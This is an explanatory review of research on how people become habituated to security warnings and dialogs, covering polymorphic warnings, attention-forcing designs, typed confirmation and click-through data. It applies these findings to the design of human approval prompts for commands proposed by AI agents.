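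Guo, Mudgal and Sikolia (2025), in *When Tuning Out Helps*, question whether habituation is always harmful. They studied misinformation warnings on short-video platforms and propose that people may stop reading the label but still react quickly to the risk it stands for. Their evidence so far comes from a pilot study. Habituation did not work that way in the phone study, where students who had seen many fixed warnings let more of the risky apps through, even though they still rated the forbidden permissions as very worrying.

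### Later research and adoption

Researchers often cite the idea, but few have tested it again. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on interfaces that protect people from manipulation by chatbots, repeats the finding that varied appearance slows habituation and adds that redesigned warnings do not prevent all unsafe actions. Guo and colleagues are comparing moving warnings with high-contrast ones. Their comparison could show which kind of change matters. Abbaraju, Harmon and Song (2019), in *Effect of Dynamic Text on Habituation to Polymorphic Warnings*, set out to study whether changing the text as well as the graphics would reduce habituation further.

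A direct replication of the phone experiment would be more useful than any of these. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) discusses a 2019 replication by Busse and colleagues, who repeated an earlier study of habituation to security warnings and added a financial incentive. Their work supports the general finding that repetition makes people less careful. However, they tested attractors as the remedy, which direct attention to an important part of the dialog, so their study adds little evidence for changing a warning's whole appearance.

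Some newer evidence comes from marketing. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), a paper on using language models to write app notifications, recommends varied wording to stop people dismissing messages unread. It reports that clicks on notifications written from a template typically fall by 15 to 25 percent over 30 days. It also cites a system called PushGen, whose AI-written messages had 18 percent more engagement than templates after four weeks. That figure alone does not show slower habituation, because the AI-written messages may have been more appealing from the first day. Getting someone to open an app is also much easier than getting them to check a dangerous request.

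*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking in a Large-Scale Dark Web CSAM* (2026), a large field study, tested different messages encouraging people who search for child sexual abuse material on the dark web to seek help. The study bears on whether changing warnings is practical, because it showed that a platform can change its messages. It left for later research whether regular changes would keep the messages effective for people who see them repeatedly.

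Software companies have shown little interest in polymorphic warnings. In 2024, Desolda and colleagues knew of no phishing warning in any browser or email client that changed its appearance. Cau and colleagues repeated the point in 2025, though the survey they cite for it dates from 2019. Google helped fund the phone experiment through a research award, so unfamiliarity with the idea doesn't fully explain the lack of adoption. The cost of building a few variations probably deters companies less than having to give up a consistent design and risk annoying their users for a benefit that one research group has measured in 102 students.

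Most approval prompts in commercial AI agent products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how people supervise agents. It compares remedies for fatigue, including letting users permanently approve a type of action and asking them to approve a whole plan at once. Both reduce how often people see prompts but don't change how the prompts look.

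## How routine notifications weaken the response to a new warning

The students in the phone experiment became habituated to the same warnings the researchers were testing. But most of the boxes people click away on a computer are routine notifications that report a finished download or offer an update, and many of them look much like security warnings. If habituation generalizes from these boxes to the warnings they resemble, people may already be habituated to a warning the first time they see it.

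*Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, by Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, explains how routine notifications could weaken the response to a new warning. The warning may match the brain's stored model of a notification closely enough that people barely examine it. People also learn to dismiss notifications by finding the button and clicking it, and they may do the same with a warning that deserves more thought. This learned routine is closer to habit than to habituation, but both make a new warning easier to dismiss unread.

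How much habituation carries over from a routine notification to a new warning should depend on how alike the two are. *Habituation as optimal filtering*, a mathematical account of habituation, treats each stimulus as a point in a space of features. The farther a new stimulus is from the familiar one, the more of the original response returns. The model assumes that the relation between two stimuli weakens exponentially with distance, so it isn't independent evidence for this pattern.

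### Early signs of carry-over

Several researchers saw signs that habituation to one message can carry over to another before anyone set out to measure the effect. Egelman and colleagues (2008) saw some participants disregard a phishing warning because they confused it with one they had seen before. Korka and colleagues, who call such carry-over a contamination effect, add that people who recognized the warning were significantly less likely to read it. Amer and Maris (2007) found that people habituated to an error message in one setting were also habituated to an identical-looking message in another.

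Sunshine and colleagues (2009) observed a different mistake. People who had correctly judged the risk behind a browser warning on a library's website applied the same judgment on a bank's website, where it was wrong. They may have read both warnings, so the cause could be poor reasoning rather than a loss of attention. In all three studies, the old and new messages were also of the same type, so none showed that harmless notifications weaken the response to a security warning.

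In the largest early study, *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in twelve versions that varied the presentation and wording. People were more likely to consent when the dialog resembled an end-user license agreement, the long legal text that people must accept before installing a program. They were less likely to consent when the request was polite or the button labels presented the decision as voluntary. The effect of politeness was surprising, because social psychologists had found that it makes people more willing to agree.

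Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory license agreements had taught people to accept anything that looked like one. They used response times, and whether people opened the online help, to distinguish careful decisions from automatic ones. The number of users and the real setting make it convincing that presentation affected acceptance, but the experiment did not vary how many license agreements people had seen, so habituation is only the presumed cause. A button that presents the choice as voluntary also makes it clear that people can refuse, so some of those who accepted the more official-looking version may have read it and thought they had no choice.

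### Fourteen notifications, then a warning

*The Fog of Warnings* reports a 2019 experiment in which Vance and colleagues varied participants' exposure to notifications. They recruited 600 Americans, with an average age of 36, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants had ten seconds to sort each picture of Batman as a cartoon or a photograph. They earned a dollar, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents that appeared to shrink by 5 cents with every mistake.

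The researchers showed participants screenshots, which let them control everything that appeared. The pictures seemed to come from random websites, and the instructions warned that visiting these sites carried the usual risks. The researchers wanted participants to think that any security warning came from an outside website and could be real. One participant, a software engineer with a background in cybersecurity, wrote afterwards that the deception had worked.

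After each picture, a notification showed the participant's score, and the participant had to click "continue." Half the participants saw a security dialog in place of the first notification. The others sorted fifteen pictures and saw fourteen notifications before the security dialog. The task ended after the security dialog, so each participant saw only one.

The researchers modeled the score notification on the box Firefox uses when a website asks for the user's location. They then tested four imitation Firefox dialogs, which they ranked by how much they resembled it:

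- a request for the user's location, the most similar
- a request to install a browser add-on
- an offer to save a program file
- an offer to open a spreadsheet containing macros, which are small embedded programs that can carry malware

The last two looked quite different from the notification. A fifth set of participants saw a picture of a yellow duck, which served as a check on tiredness, as the new screenshots did in the brain scans. The five stimuli and two positions made ten groups of about 60 people each.

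### What people clicked

The researchers report click-through as odds. When the location request came first, the odds were 0.33, a probability of 0.33 / 1.33, or about 25 percent. Fourteen notifications multiplied the odds by 2.60, to 0.86, a probability of 46 percent. The table converts the other results in the same way and includes mouse speeds and response times calculated from the published models.

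| Stimulus | Click-through, first and fifteenth | Mouse speed, first and fifteenth (pixels per millisecond) | Response time, first and fifteenth (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | 25%, 46% | 0.74, 0.84 | 4.2, 3.1 |
| Add-on request | 25%, 39% | 0.57, 0.69 | 4.9, 4.2 |
| Save a program | 3%, 3% | 0.26, 0.58 | 4.5, 4.0 |
| Open macros | 13%, 8% | 0.35, 0.54 | 3.9, 3.9 |
| Duck | not applicable | 0.57, 0.47 | 4.2, 4.0 |

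Of the four dialogs, click-through rose only for the two that resembled the notification. The increase for the location request is statistically significant but imprecise. If the true starting rate was 25 percent, the rate after fourteen notifications could be anywhere from 28 to 65 percent. The evidence of an increase for the add-on request is weaker. Its p-value of 0.047 is one-tailed, so a two-tailed test gives about 0.09, and the 95 percent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.89 to 4.24, which includes 1, or no change.

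The results for the dissimilar dialogs do not rule out an effect. Only about two people in each group saved the program, so the data are compatible with a rise from 3 percent to as much as 18 percent. Vance and colleagues also did not test whether the rate rose more for the similar pair than for the dissimilar pair, which their conclusion about similarity requires. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a two-tailed p-value of about 0.04 for that comparison, which is modest support for the conclusion.

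### Speed and attention

Across the four dialogs, people moved the mouse about 37 percent faster when the dialog followed fourteen notifications, but they did not move it significantly faster for the duck. The researchers took this as evidence that habituation to the notifications had carried over to the dialogs and that tiredness was not the cause.

The mouse data do not support their further claim that similarity increased the carry-over. Mouse speed more than doubled for the offer to save a program, which looked unlike the notification, but rose by only 13 percent for the location request. People already moved quickly on the location request when it came first, so their speed may have had less room to increase. The dialogs also had different layouts, and the distance to the button affects mouse speed. People may also have become quicker with dialog boxes of every sort, and only something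 as odd as a duck may have been different enough to slow them down.

Response times fit the claim about similarity better. After fourteen notifications, people responded about 1.1 seconds faster to the location request and 0.7 seconds faster to the add-on request. The paper's text describes the half-second drop for saving a program as no different from zero, but gives a p-value of 0.021. By a rough calculation, only responses to the location request sped up significantly more than responses to the duck. The analysis also excluded responses longer than about 8.3 seconds, which could have removed some of the most careful readers.

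People quickly got used to the score notification. The time they took to dismiss it dropped steeply and leveled off after about four showings, so a handful of harmless notifications may be enough to speed up dismissal.

Some people apparently didn't notice the warning. In a survey afterwards, those who had seen the add-on request in fifteenth place were much more likely to say they hadn't noticed it than those who had seen either of the dissimilar dialogs there. They also seemed more likely to have missed it than people who saw the location request, although the location request looked more like the notification. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if closer resemblance to the notification always made a warning easier to miss.

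### Other explanations for the rise

The duck is a reasonable but imperfect check on tiredness. A duck is more surprising after fourteen score reports than at the start, and the surprise could hide some tiredness. The duck also had no risky option to accept, so it can't directly show why more people clicked through the location request.

Habit could explain part of that rise. Participants had clicked "continue" fourteen times in a box modeled on the location request, and some may have clicked in the same area again even though they noticed the box had changed. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people may have responded faster because they had learned where and when to click, or because they were absorbed in the task. Some participants may also have reasoned that every earlier box had been a harmless part of the job and that they should accept this one to continue.

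A more serious problem is that the four dialogs differed in risk as well as appearance. Revealing a location is a different decision from saving an unknown program, and far fewer people saved the program even when that dialog came first. Someone sorting pictures of Batman has no use for a program file and can cancel without reading much, and the researchers scored canceling as the safe response. The low click-through on that dialog therefore doesn't show that its appearance made people pay attention. A better experiment would have presented the same location request in two designs, one like the notification and one unlike it.

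The notifications also came unusually fast. Fourteen arrived within a few minutes, and rapid repetition usually produces deeper habituation. The paper cites a study of 40,191 Android users who received an average of 26 notifications a day, excluding apps that send very large numbers of them. That daily total is comparable, but the notifications are spread over many hours, which leaves time for recovery. However, people have been dismissing notifications for years. Vance and colleagues mention perceptual learning, a lasting change in how the visual system handles familiar material, which could make carry-over persist after ordinary habituation has worn off. The experiment could not test this because it ended with the first warning.

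A 2025 paper by the same group, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, reported two field experiments and a brain-scan study. The group again found that habituation to notifications carried over to warnings, and that making warnings look or work differently reduced the effect. They also argue that the carry-over is unconscious and can occur even when a person knows which box is the warning. If so, teaching people to tell notifications from warnings would not be enough.

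### One template for harmless and destructive commands

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so applying them to approval prompts is an inference, though a fairly direct one for a tool that shows every command in the same template. The location request differed from the score notification in purpose, wording and buttons, and people still seem to have treated it more carelessly after fourteen notifications. A prompt to delete a database may differ from a prompt to restart a server by only a few words in the middle of the box. An engineer who has never seen the agent propose a deletion could therefore already be habituated to the deletion prompt when it first appears.

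Dissegna and colleagues find that habituation is sometimes tied to its context. If that is true here, calendar notifications may do little to dull an engineer's response to an operations tool. The agent's harmless and destructive proposals lack that separation because they appear in the same window during the same work, which probably makes the habituation worse.

This strengthens the case for making rare, serious prompts look different from routine ones, instead of varying every prompt at random. The difference should probably be large, because people in the 2019 experiment sped up even on dialogs that looked unlike the notification. A red border around the usual box may not be enough. A serious prompt could open in another part of the screen, with its own layout, and give the name of the affected system more space than the rest of the command. The experiments don't show which of these changes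 would matter most.

Giving serious prompts a special look works only while those prompts stay rare. If a tool uses that look for every command that changes anything, engineers will see it constantly and become habituated to it too. Designers will be tempted to overuse it because each team has reasons to consider its own prompt important. Böhme and Grossklags describe the underlying problem in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*. Every unnecessary prompt leaves users with less attention for other prompts, but whoever added it doesn't bear the harm. Economists call this a negative externality, and pollution is the usual example.

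A distinctive prompt would also break the design conventions that Apple and Microsoft publish for software, so it may take longer to understand. That delay matters during an outage, but engineers should rarely see the prompt, and a few extra seconds are usually worthwhile before deleting a database.

Researchers could test the idea by showing engineers the same destructive command in either the routine template or a distinctive one, both at the start of a session and after a long run of harmless prompts. If generalization is the problem, the catch rate (the share of harmful actions that engineers refuse) should fall more over the session with the routine template than with the distinctive one. Researchers should also count how often engineers refuse a necessary but drastic repair, because an alarming design might make them refuse more actions of any kind.

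## Dialogs that require a pause, a gesture or typing

An engineer can approve even a distinctive prompt without reading it. Designers can make that harder by disabling the risky button for a few seconds, or until the engineer has moved the mouse across the important line or typed it out. This interrupts habit as well as habituation, because a reflex click does nothing. But people may learn the extra step as a new routine and do that without thinking too.

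### Shuffled answers and audits

Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007), in *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs*, tested two such designs in the email program Thunderbird. When someone tried to open an attachment that might carry a virus, the program asked about the circumstances and used the answers to decide what to do. People who only want to see the attachment can give whatever answers will open it. To counter this, the polymorphic dialogs kept changing the form of the required answer and made people wait before giving it. Unlike the polymorphic warnings in the phone experiment, they changed what a person had to do. The audited dialogs also warned people that auditors would see their answers and could suspend anyone who gave unjustified ones.

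Villamarín Salomón (2009) reports results from experiments with both designs in *Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications*. His polymorphic dialogs listed the possible answers in random order and kept the final "open" option disabled for a few seconds. Participants played an office worker with ten unread emails, each with a Word document attached. They needed two of the documents for their work, and the other eight were suspicious. Everyone went through one inbox with Thunderbird's ordinary dialogs and then a second with the new ones.

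Thirteen people opened 79 percent of the suspicious attachments with the ordinary dialogs and 52 percent with the polymorphic ones. For seven other people, the share fell from 66 percent with the ordinary dialogs to 27 percent with the audited ones. The program penalized bad decisions by locking people out of their email for three minutes after the first and six minutes after the second, and from the third onward it also took a dollar from their pay. Both groups still opened nearly all the attachments they needed and took no longer to do the work.

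These experiments probably exaggerate the benefit. Villamarín Salomón dropped anyone who opened fewer than half of the suspicious attachments in the first round, which removed five of the 18 people recruited for the polymorphic test. Some of those who stayed had probably been unusually careless in that round by chance, and would have done better in the second round with any dialog. Practice could also have helped, since the ordinary dialogs always came first. The new dialogs also explained why an attachment looked suspicious, so people may have learned from the explanations rather than from the shuffling or the delay. Eight suspicious attachments in one session are too few to show whether the effect lasts.

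Unlike the other measures, the audits give people a reason to judge the attachment, but they were unpopular. People rated their willingness to recommend the program to a friend at 1.9 out of 5 for the audited version and 3.1 for the polymorphic version. Some thought it unfair to be punished for trusting a forged message from a coworker. Villamarín Salomón also tested a version that gave praise and prizes for good decisions, including opening necessary attachments. It reduced risky decisions more than punishment did, although the comparison is between separate small groups. Rewarding correct approvals as well as correct refusals would matter for approval prompts, because engineers who are punished only for harmful approvals can protect themselves by refusing everything.

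He also suggested that auditors send test messages whose risk they already know, so that they would not have to read everyone's email. A company could similarly measure how often its engineers catch harmful proposals by planting some that the system would never carry out.

### Directing attention to one field

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, took a simpler approach. They picked the one field in a dialog that matters most for the decision, such as the publisher of a program, and designed attractors to draw people's attention to it:

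- **Animated highlight:** a yellow band spreads from words on the risky button to the field over two seconds. In some versions the button stays disabled for five seconds.
- **Progressive reveal:** the text of the field disappears and fades back in over four seconds, with the button disabled until it finishes.
- **Swipe:** the person must move the mouse across the field from left to right.
- **Retype:** the person must copy the field into a box, and cannot paste.
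- **Request:** a small pop-up asks the person to look at the field, and they must click "OK."

For comparison, the researchers included a purely visual design with yellow text on black, which follows American guidance for hazard labels. None of the designs blocked the safe choice.

In the first experiment, people recruited through Mechanical Turk reviewed online games. The researchers secretly ran the last game's website, which seemed to need a software update. A fake Windows dialog listed the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft," with zeros for the o's. Each of the 2,277 people who reached this dialog saw one design.

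With the plain dialog, 61 percent of people installed the fake publisher's software and 63 percent installed the real publisher's. With the swipe, the retyping, the reveal or the delayed highlight, alone or in combination, 30 to 36 percent installed the fake publisher's software and 56 to 67 percent installed the real publisher's. The improvement was not statistically significant for the swipe alone. The request had little effect, and 55 percent of people who saw it installed the fake publisher's software.

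The yellow-on-black text did almost as well as the blocking designs, at 39 percent. Retyping was the only design that did significantly better, and only when the researchers excluded people who installed the software but could name the fake publisher afterwards. A bright color may be enough the first time someone sees a dialog.

The retyping results also show that people can read a suspicious publisher name and still install the software. Of the 96 people who saw the fake publisher with this design, 31 typed "Miicr0s0ft" and installed the software. Afterwards, 23 of them picked that name from a list, so they had apparently read it and gone ahead. The other eight could not identify the name they had typed a few minutes earlier. In pilot tests, people who noticed the name and went ahead often explained that their antivirus software would protect them.

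The second experiment, with 573 people, used a game that asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to read every file on the computer. Retyping cut the share who granted the dangerous permission from 51 to 7 percent, but also the share who granted the harmless one from 57 to 23 percent. Only about 30 people saw each version of the retyping dialog, so these figures are imprecise. Lengthening the highlight's delay from five seconds to ten also reduced harmless approvals about as much as dangerous ones. Some refusals therefore came from unwillingness to make the extra effort rather than from caution. Quitting a game does no harm, but an engineer who gives up on a tedious prompt during an outage may be refusing a good repair.

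### The same designs after many repetitions

Neither of those experiments involved repetition. In the third, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked 872 people to dismiss as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. A status line showed how many they had dismissed, and at first only the "yes" button worked. After two and a half minutes, the "no" button began to work, and the status line displayed an instruction to press it to finish early. The researchers recorded how many people did so at the first chance.

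Only 14 percent did so with the plain dialog and 15 percent with yellow-on-black text, so the visual design lost its earlier advantage. With the blocking designs, the figure ranged from 44 percent for the highlight combined with the swipe to 74 percent for retyping. The combination's figure may have been low because the highlight and the swipe's green arrow together made the text harder to read.

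Slow designs had an advantage in this test because people saw fewer dialogs before the message changed. In those two and a half minutes, a typical person dismissed 54 plain dialogs or completed only six that required retyping. The researchers partly corrected for this with another group, who saw 22 plain dialogs and still had a success rate of only 13 percent. A larger gap in the design was that nobody saw the changed message after just one or two dialogs, so the blocking designs might have slowed habituation, or they might have held more attention from the start and then lost it at the same rate.

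To find out, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues ran the experiment again with 2,567 people (*Harder to Ignore?*, 2014). This time, people saw 1, 3 or 20 ordinary dialogs before the changed one, or spent 150 seconds dismissing dialogs first. Bravo-Lillo's doctoral thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014), gives the counts behind most of the table. The two replication rows come from a 2019 repeat of the plain and swipe conditions.

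| Design | First-chance compliance after 1 dialog | After 3 | After 20 | Median time on the 20th dialog (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, original | 47% | 40% | 21% | 1.2 |
| Plain, replication | 28% | 22% | 15% | 2.0 |
| Yellow on black | 51% | 46% | 14% | 1.0 |
| Delayed highlight | 83% | 80% | 60% | 6.8 |
| Progressive reveal | 77% | 79% | 55% | 7.0 |
| Swipe, original | 58% | 54% | 55% | 3.9 |
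| Swipe, replication | 55% | 44% | 37% | 4.7 |
| Retype | 71% | 76% | 87% | 12.9 |

Compliance with the plain dialog fell by more than half as the number of dialogs rose from 1 to 20. It fell to 7 percent among people who spent 150 seconds dismissing dialogs, typically 192 of them. The paper's summary describes a threefold decrease in the proportion who complied, but between 1 and 20 dialogs only the odds of complying fell threefold.

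The delayed highlight and the reveal worked well at first but then became less effective. Perhaps the animation interested people initially, and they later learned to look elsewhere until it finished. The swipe and retyping require people to act on the field itself. Compliance barely fell with the swipe, and it rose with retyping. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that these two appeared to resist habituation.

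For the swipe, this conclusion depends on its poor start. After 20 dialogs it did no better than the reveal and slightly worse than the delayed highlight, and it looked stable only because the other two had started higher and then fallen. Bravo-Lillo acknowledges that the swipe had less room to fall. People spent a median of 39 seconds on their first swipe dialog, so some may have been too busy working out the gesture to take in the message. The 150-second groups support the conclusion better, because 59 percent complied with the swipe after a median of about 76 dialogs, compared with 44 percent for the delayed highlight after 50.

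Retyping worked better with repetition, which is odd for a measure of attention. The likely reason is that the message offered a way out of the task, and the people most tired of retyping had the strongest motive to look for one. An engineer tired of retyping in an approval prompt wants the command to run, so the 87 percent is a poor guide to how well retyping would work there.

### The replication

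In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated the plain and swipe conditions with the original software and new participants from Mechanical Turk. As in the original study, people were more likely to notice the message with the swipe than without it at every level of repetition. But compliance with the swipe fell from 55 to 37 percent as the number of dialogs rose from 1 to 20, whereas it had barely changed in the original.

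In the replication, the odds of complying fell by a factor of 2.1 with the swipe and 2.3 with the plain dialog, compared with 1.1 and 3.3 in the original experiment. The replication thus supports the claim that a swipe makes people more attentive, but not the claim that it keeps repetition from reducing their attention.

It does not refute that second claim either. Each group had only about 90 to 100 people, and a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the difference between the two studies. The plain dialog also started much lower in the replication, at 28 percent instead of 47, which left less room for a decline. Busse and colleagues suggest that the pool of workers on Mechanical Turk may have changed, or that workers had become more experienced with studies. They also paid participants one dollar, as the original researchers had, without adjusting for inflation.

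Both versions of the experiment tested something simpler than an approval decision. The status line showed which button to press, so anyone who read it knew what to do. In all the earlier dialogs, the line had contained nothing useful, so it was sensible to ignore it. The server name in an approval prompt matters every time, which might help keep people reading it, but an engineer also has to work out whether it is the right server.

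### Putting money at stake

Nobody in those experiments lost anything by missing the message, so Busse and colleagues ran a second study, with 1,236 people. Each dialog appeared before an inspirational quotation and named the quotation's signer. Participants were told to accept quotations signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown." Both buttons worked from the start, except that people in the swipe groups had to swipe before they could accept.

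Some participants could build up a bonus of 50 cents, earning either 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance. They lost the entire bonus if they accepted a quotation from an unknown signer, though the researchers offered everyone the full amount in the end. Participants saw 1, 3 or 20 harmless dialogs, followed by a test phase of 41 dialogs that always began with a harmful one.

The bonuses lowered the share of non-compliant clicks by 12 percentage points with the small steps and 14 with the large ones. These estimates are too close, and their margins of error too wide, to support Busse and colleagues' conclusion that more money per click had a greater effect.

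This comparison, which the brain-scan experiments lacked, shows that motivation matters, but not that it prevents habituation. The researchers tried statistical models that let the bonus's effect vary with the number of earlier dialogs, but the best-fitting model left this out. The bonus seems to have reduced mistakes by about the same amount whether people had seen 1 dialog or 20, which fits Steiner and Barry's result with tone counting.

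Without a swipe, people who had seen 20 harmless dialogs had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than those who had seen one. With a swipe, the difference was about one point. The swipe gave no significant benefit to people who had seen one or three harmless dialogs, although the paper states that it reduced mistakes in general. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the swipe protects against the effect of repetition, contrary to what the replication found.

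But the groups also differed in how often they saw harmful dialogs in the test phase. About half the dialogs were harmful for people who had started with one harmless dialog, a quarter for those who had started with three, and only about three of the 41 for those who had started with 20. The researchers did this to keep the frequency of harmful dialogs roughly constant for each person. The 20-dialog group therefore had both more repetition and less reason to expect a harmful dialog. People who have just seen several harmful dialogs will naturally keep checking the signer. The extra mistakes, and the swipe's success in preventing them, could be due to the rarity of harmful dialogs as much as to habituation.

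Engineers usually face the two together, since a reliable agent makes many harmless proposals for each harmful one. The swipe's benefit in the 20-dialog group is therefore encouraging, whatever its cause. Swiping reduced mistakes by 15 points more in that group than in the group that had seen one dialog, though the margin of error runs from 3 to 26 points.

Losing money also made people slightly more careful. Among those who could earn a bonus, people who lost more on their first mistake tended to avoid more losses afterwards, but the correlation was only 0.13.

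### The cost in time

Swiping soon becomes quick, and by the 20th dialog it added about 2.7 seconds compared with a plain dialog, in both the original experiment and the replication. The delayed highlight and the reveal each added nearly 6 seconds, and retyping added almost 12. Over forty prompts, the added time would be nearly two minutes for swiping, almost four for either timed design and about eight for retyping. A short server name would take less time to type than the sentences in the experiment.

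These dialogs take much longer the first time someone sees one. People needed a median of 57 seconds for their first retyping dialog, compared with 10 seconds for a plain one, so an engineer should not see one for the first time during an outage.

Some of the added time is intended, because people spend it reading the field. The rest is wasted when the action is harmless, as most actions are. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected people to find retyping very annoying and thought it might suit decisions where a mistake would be especially serious. If retyping were limited to those decisions, it would take an engineer a few seconds a week and would stay unusual, which should slow habituation to it.

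### Typing a resource's name before deleting it

GitHub, which stores software projects, already makes people type a project's name before deleting it, and several cloud providers do the same for databases and stored files. None of the experiments above tested typed confirmation for deletions, but retyping the publisher's name is a close equivalent.

Requiring users to type a database's name before deleting it protects well against slips. Someone who meant to delete the test database but clicked on the live one may notice while typing "live." The requirement also stops a reflex click, and typing one database's name out of habit won't confirm the deletion of a different one.

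Typing a name to confirm an action is a weaker safeguard when the user is mistaken about what the name refers to. If an engineer wrongly thinks that "orders-2" is an unused copy, they will type "orders-2" correctly and delete the customers' orders. Typing does little to make someone reconsider, as shown by the people who typed "Miicr0s0ft" and then installed the software. Many tools also display the name above the box, so people can copy it letter by letter, or paste it if the tool allows, without checking that it is the one they meant.

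This problem is worse when an AI agent has chosen the target. A person who sets out to delete something already has a target in mind and can compare it with the name on the screen. An engineer reviewing an agent's proposal may have no target in mind until the prompt names one, so copying the name only repeats the agent's choice. The tool could instead hide the name, ask the engineer which database they expect the agent to delete, and block the action if the answers differ. The engineer would then have to decide before the agent's choice could influence them. This check would be slow, and it would sometimes block a correct repair because the engineer was wrong.

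### Number matching in sign-in approvals

Many companies ask employees to confirm each sign-in by tapping "approve" on their phones. An attacker who has stolen a password can send one request after another until the employee taps "approve" out of habit or exasperation. Microsoft's Authenticator app uses number matching, which requires the employee to type a number shown on the sign-in screen into the phone.

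Number matching can block an attacker's sign-in even when the employee has stopped reading the requests. The number appears on the attacker's screen, so the employee has nothing to type and cannot approve the request by reflex. Entering the number for genuine sign-ins can therefore become a mindless routine without much harm. The attacker's remaining option is to trick the employee into entering the number, for example by phoning and pretending to be from the IT department.

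Copying the design into an approval prompt would lose this protection. If the tool displayed a number beside each command, harmful commands would have one too, and typing it would prove only that the engineer had looked at the screen. The engineer would have to enter something that matches only when the action is right. For example, the tool could ask for the name of the failing server as it appears in the monitoring system's alert, and block the restart if the agent had picked a different one. Even an engineer typing the name by rote would catch an agent that had picked the wrong server, but not one that proposed the wrong repair for the right server.

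## Reasons other than repetition for ignoring a warning

Pauses, gestures and new colors can get people to look at a dialog, but they do much less for someone who reads it and disagrees with it, can't understand it, or has concluded that such dialogs are almost never worth reading.

### When reading costs more than it saves

People who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally, according to Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, compared the time that advice costs everyone who follows it with the harm it prevents for the few who would otherwise become victims. He argued that advice does more harm than good unless its cost is lower than the reduction in risk multiplied by the size of the loss. For a dialog, the reduction in risk is the chance that the action is harmful, multiplied by the chance that reading prevents the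 harm. Reading therefore pays only if

*C* < *p* × *r* × *H*

where *C* is the cost of reading, *p* the chance of harm, *r* the chance that reading prevents it and *H* the loss.

Herley's main example was phishing, in which a fake website steals people's passwords. He used an estimate that phishing catches 0.37 percent of users a year and assumed that each victim loses ten hours clearing up. The average user therefore loses 2.2 minutes a year. Someone who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would spend 164 times as long as the average user loses to phishing. Herley also calculated that following advice that halves the risk should take less than 0.36 seconds a day, but he forgot to apply the halving, so the correct limit is 0.18 seconds.

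Browsers show a certificate warning when they can't verify a website's identity. Herley knew of no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm, and he concluded that practically all of them were false alarms caused by badly configured but legitimate sites. This lack of evidence is weak support, since someone who turned back from a real attack would probably never learn that it was one. His stronger argument is that phishing sites at the time almost never used certificates, so they did not trigger the warning.

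Suppose that reading a certificate warning takes five seconds and prevents half of all attacks, and that a successful attack takes up ten hours (36,000 seconds) of the user's time. Reading warnings then saves time on average only if more than one in 3,600 signals a real attack. If only one in a million does, the user spends five seconds reading each warning to save an average of 0.018 seconds.

Suppose an AI agent proposes deleting a production database. One such proposal in 200 names the wrong database, a wrong deletion loses the company 500 hours of work, and an engineer who reads the prompt catches half of these errors. Reading the prompt then saves an average of 0.005 × 0.5 × 500 hours, or 75 minutes, and takes perhaps 30 seconds. Even if each second of delay during an outage is as bad as losing 20 seconds of an engineer's time, the engineer should read it.

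A tool that shows routine and destructive commands in the same template makes this harder, because the engineer must decide whether to read a prompt without knowing what it contains. If one prompt in 1,000 proposes such a deletion and the rest are harmless, reading saves an average of only 4.5 seconds per prompt, before subtracting the time spent reading. An engineer who spends 30 seconds on each one loses time overall, so skipping them all can look sensible until the deletion appears. Outside an outage, a one-second glance for the word "delete" would save more time than it takes. A distinctive design for deletions would make even that glance unnecessary.

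People also have less reason to heed a warning when someone else bears the loss. Herley pointed out that American banks usually refund stolen money, which leaves customers little reason to make an effort. Similarly, reading a prompt delays an engineer immediately, while the company bears most of the damage from a bad command. The engineer may therefore have good personal reasons to skip prompts that the company would want them to read. This helps explain why a bonus made people more careful in Busse and colleagues' experiment.

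Herley's inequality is sound, but it doesn't show that people ignore warnings because they have weighed the effort against the benefit. He treats their failure to follow advice as evidence that it takes too much effort, but habituated people would ignore the advice too. Korka and colleagues cite an experiment by Redmiles and colleagues in which rationality accounted for only 48 to 56 percent of people's security decisions, even though the costs and benefits were clearly identified. Herley also noted that he was not encouraging anyone to ignore security policies.

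### What browser users do with real warnings

If people ignored warnings mainly because they had seen so many, they would ignore most warnings in everyday browsing. Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this in *Alice in Warningland* with data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it with the browsers' makers. The data covered 25.4 million warnings, nearly all from May and June 2013. The table shows how often people clicked through.

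| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may install harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings of every type except Chrome's certificate warning. They were much more likely to heed malware and phishing warnings, which are almost always correct, than certificate warnings, which are often false. Herley's argument predicts this difference, although the warnings also differed in appearance and wording.

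People clicked through certificate warnings more often in Chrome than in Firefox, and the 37-point gap has several possible causes. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one. Akhawe and Felt doubted that this mattered much, because Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took more clicks than Firefox's and people still clicked through them more often. Chrome also blocked access completely when certificates failed on certain important sites, such as PayPal, so its users had fewer chances to turn back voluntarily. This could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

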